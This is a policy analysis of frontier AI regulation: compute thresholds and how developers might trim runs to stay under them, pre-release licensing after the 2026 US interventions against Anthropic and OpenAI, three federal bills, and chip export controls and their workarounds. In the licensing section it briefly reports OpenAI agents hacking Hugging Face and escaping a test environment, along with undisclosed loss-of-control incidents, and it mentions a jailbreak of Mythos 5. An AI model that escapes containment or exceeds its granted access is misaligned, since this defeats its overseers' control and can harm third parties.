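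### Counting operations the same way

Even a good proxy fails if two developers with identical models report different totals. Developers can use either of the two methods described earlier, calculating the total from the hardware used or counting six operations per weight for each token of data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer who got 0.8 × 10^25 operations with one method and 1.12 × 10^25 with the other would be under the EU's threshold by the first count and over it by the second.

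One proposal is for developers to report the figures from both methods and for regulators to use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this case the mean is 0.95 × 10^25, just under the 10^25 threshold. This rule removes the incentive to choose the more convenient method. The remaining error is small compared with the tenfold steps in which legislators set thresholds, and it matters only for training runs close to a threshold.

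Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. The EU act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, include the computation used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model). Erben and colleagues would exclude it when any other developer could reuse the data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

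According to Epoch AI, about 25% of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, went to generating synthetic data. If the regulator doesn't count that compute, a model with the same share and a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be counted at 0.9 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold.

The same difficulty is greater in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would make the total more than 500 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would count both, since those moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. As a general rule, they include any computing that changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.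 California's definition mentions reinforcement learning but contains no such rule.

Some developers now keep updating a model for months, so its total training compute rises gradually, with no obvious point at which to notify regulators.

Compute thresholds also depend on honest reporting, because developers usually keep their compute totals secret and regulators mostly see what developers send them. A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it up, which would be hard for regulators to detect. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This check relies on the premise that compute tracks capability, which has weakened more than any other. It would flag a company that had found a better training method and reported its totals truthfully, and Anthropic would be an obvious candidate after December 2026.

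### Cutting a run to fit under the line

A simple model shows how strong the temptation to stay under a threshold might be. All the numbers are illustrative. Let a developer's profit from a training run of x FLOP be

profit = a ln(x) − c·x

Suppose a developer's income grows as a × ln(x), where x is the number of operations it uses, so each doubling of compute adds the same income. If each operation costs c, profit is highest at x = a ÷ c, where the developer spends a on compute. Let a be $50 million, and let crossing the threshold add $5 million in compliance costs.

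Now let r be the planned run divided by the threshold. A developer who cuts the run back to the threshold loses a·ln(r) in income and saves a − a/r in computing, so the net loss is

a(ln r − 1 + 1/r)

| Planned run ÷ threshold (r) | Loss from cutting back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.2 million | cut back |
| 1.25 | $1.2 million | cut back |
| 1.5 | $3.6 million | cut back |
| 1.62 | $5.0 million | about equal |
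| 2 | $9.7 million | comply |
| 3 | $21.6 million | comply |

Developers who plan training runs of up to about 1.62 times the threshold cut them back to the threshold, an effect called bunching. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 cuts it to 10^26, and no runs remain between 10^26 and about 1.62 × 10^26. A small cut from the most profitable size loses little profit because the last few percent of a run adds almost as much cost as revenue.

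The break-even depends only on the ratio of compliance costs to compute costs, which is one tenth here. If the developer spends $500 million on compute and compliance still costs $5 million, the break-even falls to about 1.16 times the threshold. If compliance and compute each cost $50 million, it rises to about 6.3 times the threshold. Heavy duties on companies with modest budgets should therefore cause much more bunching than light duties on rich companies.

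A developer that has already crossed California's line with one model gains little by trimming the next to stay below it, because the company-wide duties apply anyway. But cutting back sacrifices less capability if developers can recover some of it by methods the law does not count. If they can recover half of the loss at little cost, the break-even in the example rises from 1.62 to about 2.03. Drift therefore makes avoidance easier, and a threshold that counts too little can end up with both drift and avoidance.

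There is no good evidence yet that developers keep their training runs just below either threshold. The Claude disclosure does not provide any, since a company that trims its runs should end up just below 10^26, and many of these models were far below it. Secrecy also makes the question hard to study, because a researcher would need the sizes of many runs from before and after the law to see whether a cluster appeared below the threshold and a gap above it. So few companies train the largest models that even a complete list might not show a clear pattern.

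Erben and colleagues worry about a slower effect, in which thresholds steer research towards methods that use little compute and away from compute-intensive ones that might prove valuable later. This effect would also be hard to detect, because developers already have commercial reasons to prefer methods that use less compute.

### Compute as a first filter

The case for thresholds does not depend on compute measuring danger precisely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute as a regulatory measure in 2024, and the Joint Research Centre study that Heim co-wrote in 2025 recommends thresholds only as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. A regulator can know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and outsiders can check the amount without seeing the code. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on developers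 who can pay for them. Other measures do worse on these points. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI also expects new capabilities to keep appearing at the highest levels of compute spending.

The modest version assumes only that models trained with more compute are more capable. A threshold that catches some harmless models does little damage if the examination that follows is quick, and the EU can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But the assumption fails if some developers use compute much more efficiently than others. If one company needs a quarter of the compute that its competitor needs for the same capability, its model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations matches the competitor's trained with 2 × 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 imposes duties only on the competitor.

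Officials also have to be able to handle the number of models a compute threshold captures. In 2025, Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on the frontier. Outsiders cannot check the forecast by counting models because developers are secretive.

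Legislators could avoid choosing a fixed amount of compute by setting a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, which would rise as runs grew. The number of models above it should stay fairly steady, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. Erben and colleagues list the drawbacks: developers cannot plan around a moving threshold, the method ignores gains in efficiency, and leading companies could influence the threshold through what they choose to disclose. If the largest known run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below it. If one company then announces a run of 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27, and its competitors may immediately lose their duties although their models are as dangerous as before.

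In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Companies would pause at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out reasoning training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in reply and supports shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using loss alone as a limit.

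### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic backed California's law in 2025, it called the law's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers, and by October a federal bill it had drafted was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raised a different objection, that the draft would have overridden too much state law.

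When Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, he put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that safety rules at 10^25 would burden smaller developers with fixed costs that richer companies could easily absorb.

The point about fixed costs is correct but limited. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the 10^25 run described earlier (10,000 H100s for 33 days) costs about $16 million. Compliance at $5 million would add almost a third to that cost, but only 0.3% to the cost of a 10^27 run on the same chips. The trimming example also suggests that a low threshold gives modest developers a stronger reason to cut back than a high one does.

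The hundredfold gap is weaker evidence because it measures compute, while Sacks's argument depends on a gap in capability. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, a model near 10^25 may be much closer to the frontier than the ratio implies. McCandlish's claim that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers is also compatible with Sacks's complaint. Anthropic expects to have more models above the threshold because it trains efficiently, but a small company would pay more relative to its revenue.

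Much of the disagreement is about whether the compute threshold is paired with a revenue test. If a federal law copied California's $500 million test for its heavier duties, a startup could train a model well above 10^25 and still escape them. Sacks's word "eventually" would still be partly right, because startups grow, but by then they could afford to comply. California's November 2026 recommendations also include baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of size, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

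Adding a revenue test does not make training compute a better proxy for capability. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations offsets a single tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and about seven months if it falls sixtyfold. Regulators who adopt 10^25 will therefore need to revisit it soon. The EU has the power to change its threshold, and California reviews its own every year.

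## Licensing and approval before release

A compute threshold only settles which models officials look at. Under licensing, officials also settle whether a model comes out, so a wrong guess about how developers will react costs more. The case for licensing depends on four premises:

1. Developers will apply for approval. They will not move abroad, put off releases or keep their strongest models for internal use.
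2. The regulator's criteria and timing will be steady enough to plan around.
3. The cost of approval will not change who competes.
4. Review makes the released model safer.

The United States put the first two to a rough test in the summer of 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

### How a voluntary scheme came to hold models back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. By May the White House had drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days with such models before other trusted partners got them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump pulled the draft hours before the signing ceremony because of worries that it would slow American companies in their race with China, according to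 an article in the online law journal Just Security. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary.

Another Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully have gone further, because mandatory approval would have needed authority from an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly have blocked any attempt without that authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied an existing power, export control, to models already on sale.

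According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US government letter on 12 June told the company to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

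According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders cannot check either side's claims because the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Both models returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

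OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its plans for a new family of models, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" but called it the best way to reach wider access. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

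Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues in the Center's article that no single step created a licence, but that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every later developer. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of American politics, also described the June order as an involuntary approval regime in practice.

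The label fits the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, since the developer waited for officials before selling to the public, but it fits the Anthropic case less well. Applicants know about a licence requirement beforehand, whereas Anthropic had already released its models when the letter arrived. Withdrawing a product after launch is closer to a recall. Conner also writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic says it spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the safeguards with the US government.

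### What two cases can show

Both companies did what officials asked, and neither moved abroad. This supports the first premise only weakly. Even if each developer independently had a 78% chance of refusing such a request, two developers would both accept about 5% of the time, so two acceptances are compatible with the possibility that most developers would refuse. The cases were not independent either, since OpenAI made its choice two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic.

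Analysts normally have to guess what a company would have done without a rule, but in the OpenAI case, Altman said the company would have launched openly on 26 June. The request therefore delayed general availability by about 12 days. Whether it prevented any harm is unknown, because nobody has published what the partners or officials found in that time.

Other developers could draw opposite lessons from Anthropic's experience. They could decide to clear everything with officials first, as OpenAI did, or they could conclude that early cooperation offers little protection and gives the government material it may later use. Developers who drew the second lesson would share less or share later, and the public would have no way of noticing. Customers abroad who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to the model in an evening, which is a reason to keep an open-weight or non-American model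 in reserve.

Requiring approval before release does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to write code and do research. If approval is slow, the company still benefits from the model while the gap grows between what it has and what outsiders have seen. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, which a release approval requirement would not have covered. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require independent examination before both internal and external deployment. They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

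### Waiting when nobody knows how long

The second premise held up poorly in 2026. The government's access window shrank from 90 days in a draft to 30 within weeks, and ten days later a different department acted under a different law. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules that left the industry in major uncertainty. By late June, some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider building up to 30 days of government access into their release schedules. Developers could plan for that access but not for the framework itself, which officials finished in August and kept secret.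 The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

Developers lose less from a review when they can predict how long it will take. If a developer replaces its best model every 180 days, a surprise hold of 30 days removes a sixth of the new model's time on sale, assuming the next model still arrives on schedule. A developer that knows every model will spend 30 days in review can submit each one while its own safety testing is still running. If that testing takes a month anyway, the review adds almost no delay. Even if the two cannot overlap, the whole release schedule shifts by a month once, and each model then sells for its full 180 days. The developer would still have a permanent lag of 30 days behind any competitor outside the system, which may matter a great deal for a company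 with a close rival in China.

A regulator with too few staff can also lose control of its schedule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release gate binds only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models. The paper counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released four models a year and each review occupied one team for 30 days, the reviews would take 600 team-days. Two teams could just manage that in a year if the releases were evenly spaced. But developers tend to respond to one another's launches with their own, so several models could easily arrive in the same month. The regulator would then have to delay its decisions or rush them.

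### What drug and device approval shows

Medicine provides more evidence about how approval affects competition than two events in one summer can, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided on thousands of products and researchers have studied the waiting times.

The economist Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined high-risk medical devices, which need full approval before sale, and compared the first device of each FDA-defined type with later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies a review of about 21 months for later devices. Stern estimated that the extra delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to go first, as one would expect if going first is expensive.

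Stern found that review times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the difficulty of judging new technology explains little of the delay. Review times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. This suggests that pioneers were delayed mostly by the regulator's uncertainty about what evidence to demand, and that followers benefited once somebody else had settled the question.

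Drugs show the reverse pattern. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported in a 2010 study of FDA reviews that later drugs for a disease tended to wait longer than earlier ones. One likely reason is that patients with no treatment press hard for the first drug, while a fifth drug adds less, so there is less pressure to approve it. Whether licensing favours pioneers or followers therefore depends on how well the agency understands the product and who is waiting for it.

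Approval can also make new products scarcer. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They attributed most of the difference to the stricter American rules, which they concluded had probably doubled the cost of a new drug. Britain is an imperfect control because it tightened its own oversight in the same decade, but without the comparison the American law might have been blamed for the whole sixfold fall.

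*Regulating the Innovators* (2023), by the economist Parker Rogers, compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lighter class of regulation with similar devices whose rules stayed the same. After the move, more firms entered, innovation rose, and small and inexperienced firms gained most. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell. In American law, full approval of a device blocks many injury claims against its maker. Rogers argues that firms took more care with safety because lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits.

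These results bear on the third and fourth premises. Stern's finding about guidelines applies well to AI because it concerns an agency that has not yet decided what counts as good evidence. American officials are in that position with AI, and by keeping their framework secret they withhold the kind of guidance that seems to have shortened device reviews. The length of the delays is a poor guide for AI because drugs sell for much longer than models do. A drug sells under patent for a decade or so, and a 7.2-month delay takes about 5% of 12 years, while an unexpected 30-day delay takes a sixth of the life of a model replaced every six months.

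Rogers's result on safety needs the most caution. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices it already thought fairly safe, so the study can't show what would happen if it did the same for the riskiest ones. Device injuries are also common enough to count and small enough for a court to compensate, unlike the harm from an engineered pandemic. But the point about lawsuits is useful to anyone drafting an AI licence, because if approval also shields the developer from liability, it removes one reason to be careful.

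Review before release could lose its benefit if developers rely on the regulator and test less. Suppose a developer's own testing catches 80% of dangerous flaws and the regulator, working independently, catches half of what remains. Review then cuts the share of flaws that get through from 20% to 10%. But if the developer relies on the regulator and its own detection rate falls to 50%, 25% get through, more than with no review at all. In this example, review helps only if the developer's detection rate stays above 60%. No study has measured whether AI developers test less when a regulator also checks their work, and a company that fears rejection might well test harder. Judging the effect of review therefore requires knowing how developers change their testing, as well as how many flaws the regulator catches.

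Deadlines also risk rushing reviewers into unsafe approvals. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for target dates for its reviews. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered just before those dates, and that those drugs later had more safety withdrawals and severe warnings. Difficult applications may take until the deadline, which would explain part of the pattern. Still, the target dates give the FDA roughly six to ten months or more to review a new drug, whereas the June order gives officials at most 30 days with a frontier model before trusted partners get it.

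### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they need developers to do.

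| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | required before each release | government can block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous | government can block dangerous models |
| Federal safety standards | enforced through approval | binding, set by the government | none that bind |
| Who tests | independent verification organisations | government evaluators inside the companies | independent verification organisations |
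| What it mainly counts on | developers apply, and do not simply keep strong models in-house | developers give resident evaluators a true view of their work, and do not rush before the rules start | developers act on outside findings although no federal standard obliges them to |

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing regime of the three, and Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. It would strengthen the second premise, because a statute is public and developers would know they had to apply. The first premise would remain weak, because the approval requirement applies at release. The Act's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

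Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would therefore have much less to gain from holding a model back from release. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would preserve the liability pressure that approval removed in the device market. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and the bill as a floor for the states.

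The bill's weak point is its timetable. The power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. People react to a rule as soon as they expect it, as Lucas argued about inflation, so a developer could spend those months releasing as much as possible before the new measures apply. Hashim and colleagues worry mainly that AI will advance too far during the delay, and a rush of releases would add to that problem.

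The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers, so they would have the least reason to evade it. But the government could still block a model without having set a binding standard for what counts as safe. Developers would then have to plan around officials' judgement, much as they have since June 2026. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defends licensed private verifiers on the ground that no tests can yet show a model is safe. If that is right, it is an equally good reason to doubt that the MONITOR Act's approvals would mean much at first.

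### Capture, and harm that cannot be undone

An old objection to licensing is that the licensed industry ends up controlling it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, because a few firms with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Such regulatory capture could keep newcomers out. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a "competitive moat" around incumbents.

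Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, extends the objection in an essay on the political economy of AI regulation. He argues that, besides AI companies, professions and businesses that expect to lose from AI would try to influence a licensing agency. They would press it to delay or restrict models, and could justify this on safety grounds. An agency created to prevent catastrophes could end up protecting existing jobs and firms.

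The executive might also use approval power for its own ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. Conner, whose politics are quite different, says officials could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order may have had more to do with the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic than with the model. The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence against this, because it went to a company that had signed a contract with the Defense Department.

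So far, large developers seem to be pushing for lighter duties rather than using licensing to keep out competitors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, but the company resisted a lasting version once it had experienced something similar. The lobbying over the May draft was for a shorter window. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged its leaked bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. This points to a different kind of industry capture, in which an agency approves whatever it receives and endorses models it has barely examined. Incumbents may want licensing to keep out smaller rivals later, when those rivals are closer to catching up.

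Supporters of approval argue that if a model could help someone release an engineered virus, fines and lawsuits would come too late, so somebody has to check it before release. This argument doesn't require the danger to be likely. Suppose a month's delay costs society $200 million in lost use, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Review is then worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Regulatory capture raises the cost of review, since a captured agency also delays harmless models and reduces competition, and it lowers the benefit if reviews become a formality. Nobody knows the probabilities well enough to say whether a real agency would reduce the risk by more than 0.2 points.

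A company can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models used by hundreds of millions of people on the evening it received the order, but by then an attacker may already have done the damage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, so approval before release is the only check. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for capable open-weight models. An American licence covers only some of those, and anyone in the United States can download the rest from abroad.

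## Export controls on chips and computing

An American licensing law has no hold over a developer in Hangzhou that never sells in the United States. Chip controls can reach that developer, because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs or tools, wherever the factory is. They slow Chinese AI only if five premises hold:

1. Chip makers, resellers and cloud providers comply.
2. Buyers who lose the chips find no adequate substitute in the time that matters.
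3. Their government does not use the controls to build up a chip industry at home.
4. The controlling country's companies keep their lead without the lost sales.
5. The policy stays steady.

As early as Washington's tightening of the rules in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In*, a paper by China analysts, described an "implicit assumption" that industry and partner countries would stop resisting and comply, and a bet that time favored the United States.

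### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chip makers have mostly obeyed the letter of the rules, which was easier to do than the drafters wanted. Nvidia redesigned chips for China, the A800 and H800, which were legal until the rules changed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes this to two misjudgements in the 2022 rule. Officials underestimated how far a developer can get by running many weaker chips together. They also relied too heavily on a limit for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data during training. A manufacturer could understate that speed, or sell a chip whose speed the customer could adjust later.

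Some resellers broke the rules outright. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one data centre could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days, but the smuggled chips surely weren't all H100s in one data centre. Smuggled chips also cost more and arrive in scattered lots. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an analyst who thinks that, even with this much smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI.

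Renting chips through the cloud was probably the more important gap, and it was legal. For nearly twenty years, American policy had not treated selling cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip that it was not allowed to import. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100. By early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was calling the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Chinese developers got the computing power even though the chip makers were complying with the controls.

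In November 2026 several parties tried to limit China's workarounds to export controls. Nvidia reportedly told its data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider can easily meet this target without changing much. One with $100 million of Chinese revenue meets it by earning about $104 million elsewhere, without turning away any Chinese customers.

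The Commerce Department then issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A data centre that uses controlled chips needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
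- Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be passed on. Deals with qualifying American-owned customers are exempt.
- Factories that make chips for outside designers have fewer ways to show that a design falls outside the controls.

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the department also added seven South-East Asian entities to its restricted list on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers.

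The rule closes the old loophole but relies on a new assumption about how companies will respond. A data-centre operator in Malaysia now has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, but has a commercial reason not to investigate thoroughly. A developer could also split its demand among several providers, each of which might argue that its own share is not "significant".

Early reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese developers. Z.ai had fallen behind on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its major release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to Reuters reporting in ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). These reports came within about two weeks of the rule, so Z.ai's model was probably late for some other reason as well, or because providers had started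 dropping Chinese customers before the rule required it. Moonshot's warning is a forecast, and the company would benefit if the US relaxed the rule or the Chinese government offered help.

### Learning from other people's models

Developers short of chips can also save computing by distilling a stronger model. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique.

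Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and nobody outside the companies can see what the training data contained.

The answer matters for judging the chip controls. If the American official is right, the chip shortage was real, and Chinese developers got around part of it in a way the controls were not designed to prevent. Washington would then need American labs to catch and block suspicious accounts. If the other two are right, Chinese researchers have learned to do more with less computing power, and American companies cannot undo that by closing accounts.

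Distillation is also a limited substitute. It saves much of the work of finding out what good training data looks like, but the developer still needs a stronger model to copy, chips to train the new model, and many more chips to serve it to customers. A company that relies on distillation can stay a few months behind for a long time, but would have trouble getting ahead.

### Beijing's part in the shortage

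China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. The government set up a large semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made chips a priority the following year. Much of the present effort would therefore exist without the controls, and only what they added counts as a response to them.

China is clearly making some additional effort to replace foreign chips with its own. Huawei's founder told President Xi in February 2025 that he led a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency, according to the Cipher Brief, although a supplier has an incentive to give its government good news. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites market sources who said that by July 2026 Beijing was directly pressing the big AI companies to use more local chips.

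Chinese officials also decide which Nvidia chips their companies may buy. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many of one Nvidia workstation chip they planned to buy, and told some companies it intended to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips, report says* (2026). Industry executives expected the chip to fall outside the American limits. Asked about the report, Nvidia blamed both American controls and China's import limits. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which argues that Beijing eventually wants Nvidia out of the market but still needs it.

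A Chinese buyer may therefore need the consent of two governments. This makes the effect of the American rule harder to isolate, because Beijing might have kept out some of the same chips anyway. It also weakens the argument for loosening the controls to keep China dependent on Nvidia, since American officials who do so are assuming that Beijing will let Chinese companies rely on Nvidia's chips.

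The November rule pushed buyers towards domestic suppliers, as Beijing wants. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to these suppliers, and Tencent is considering moving as much as half, according to Faisal (2026) in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*. The companies have not settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

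Whether this money produces more Chinese chips depends on what limits production. Critics of the controls assume that the limit is demand. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours open technology trade, argues that pushing American firms out gives Chinese rivals greater scale. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many are sold, so a bigger home market lowers the cost per chip. Customers who switch also have to write software for the new chips, which makes switching easier for the next customer.

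But if Chinese factories are already making as many advanced chips as their equipment allows, more spending by Tencent mostly raises prices, at least for a few years. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make such chips, and on this view Chinese output depends more on those restrictions than on whether Nvidia sells to China. The two sides agree on which way buyers will respond but disagree on how quickly factories can increase production.

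### Studies of earlier controls

Economists have measured how Chinese firms responded to earlier American controls, and at first sight they contradict one another.

The study that critics of controls like best is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines a June 2007 rule restricting exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The study has an unusually good comparison group because the draft rule covered 77 product codes and officials dropped 18 of them after a review. Over the period from 2000 to 2013, it compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and it treats any difference that emerged after 2007 as the rule's effect.

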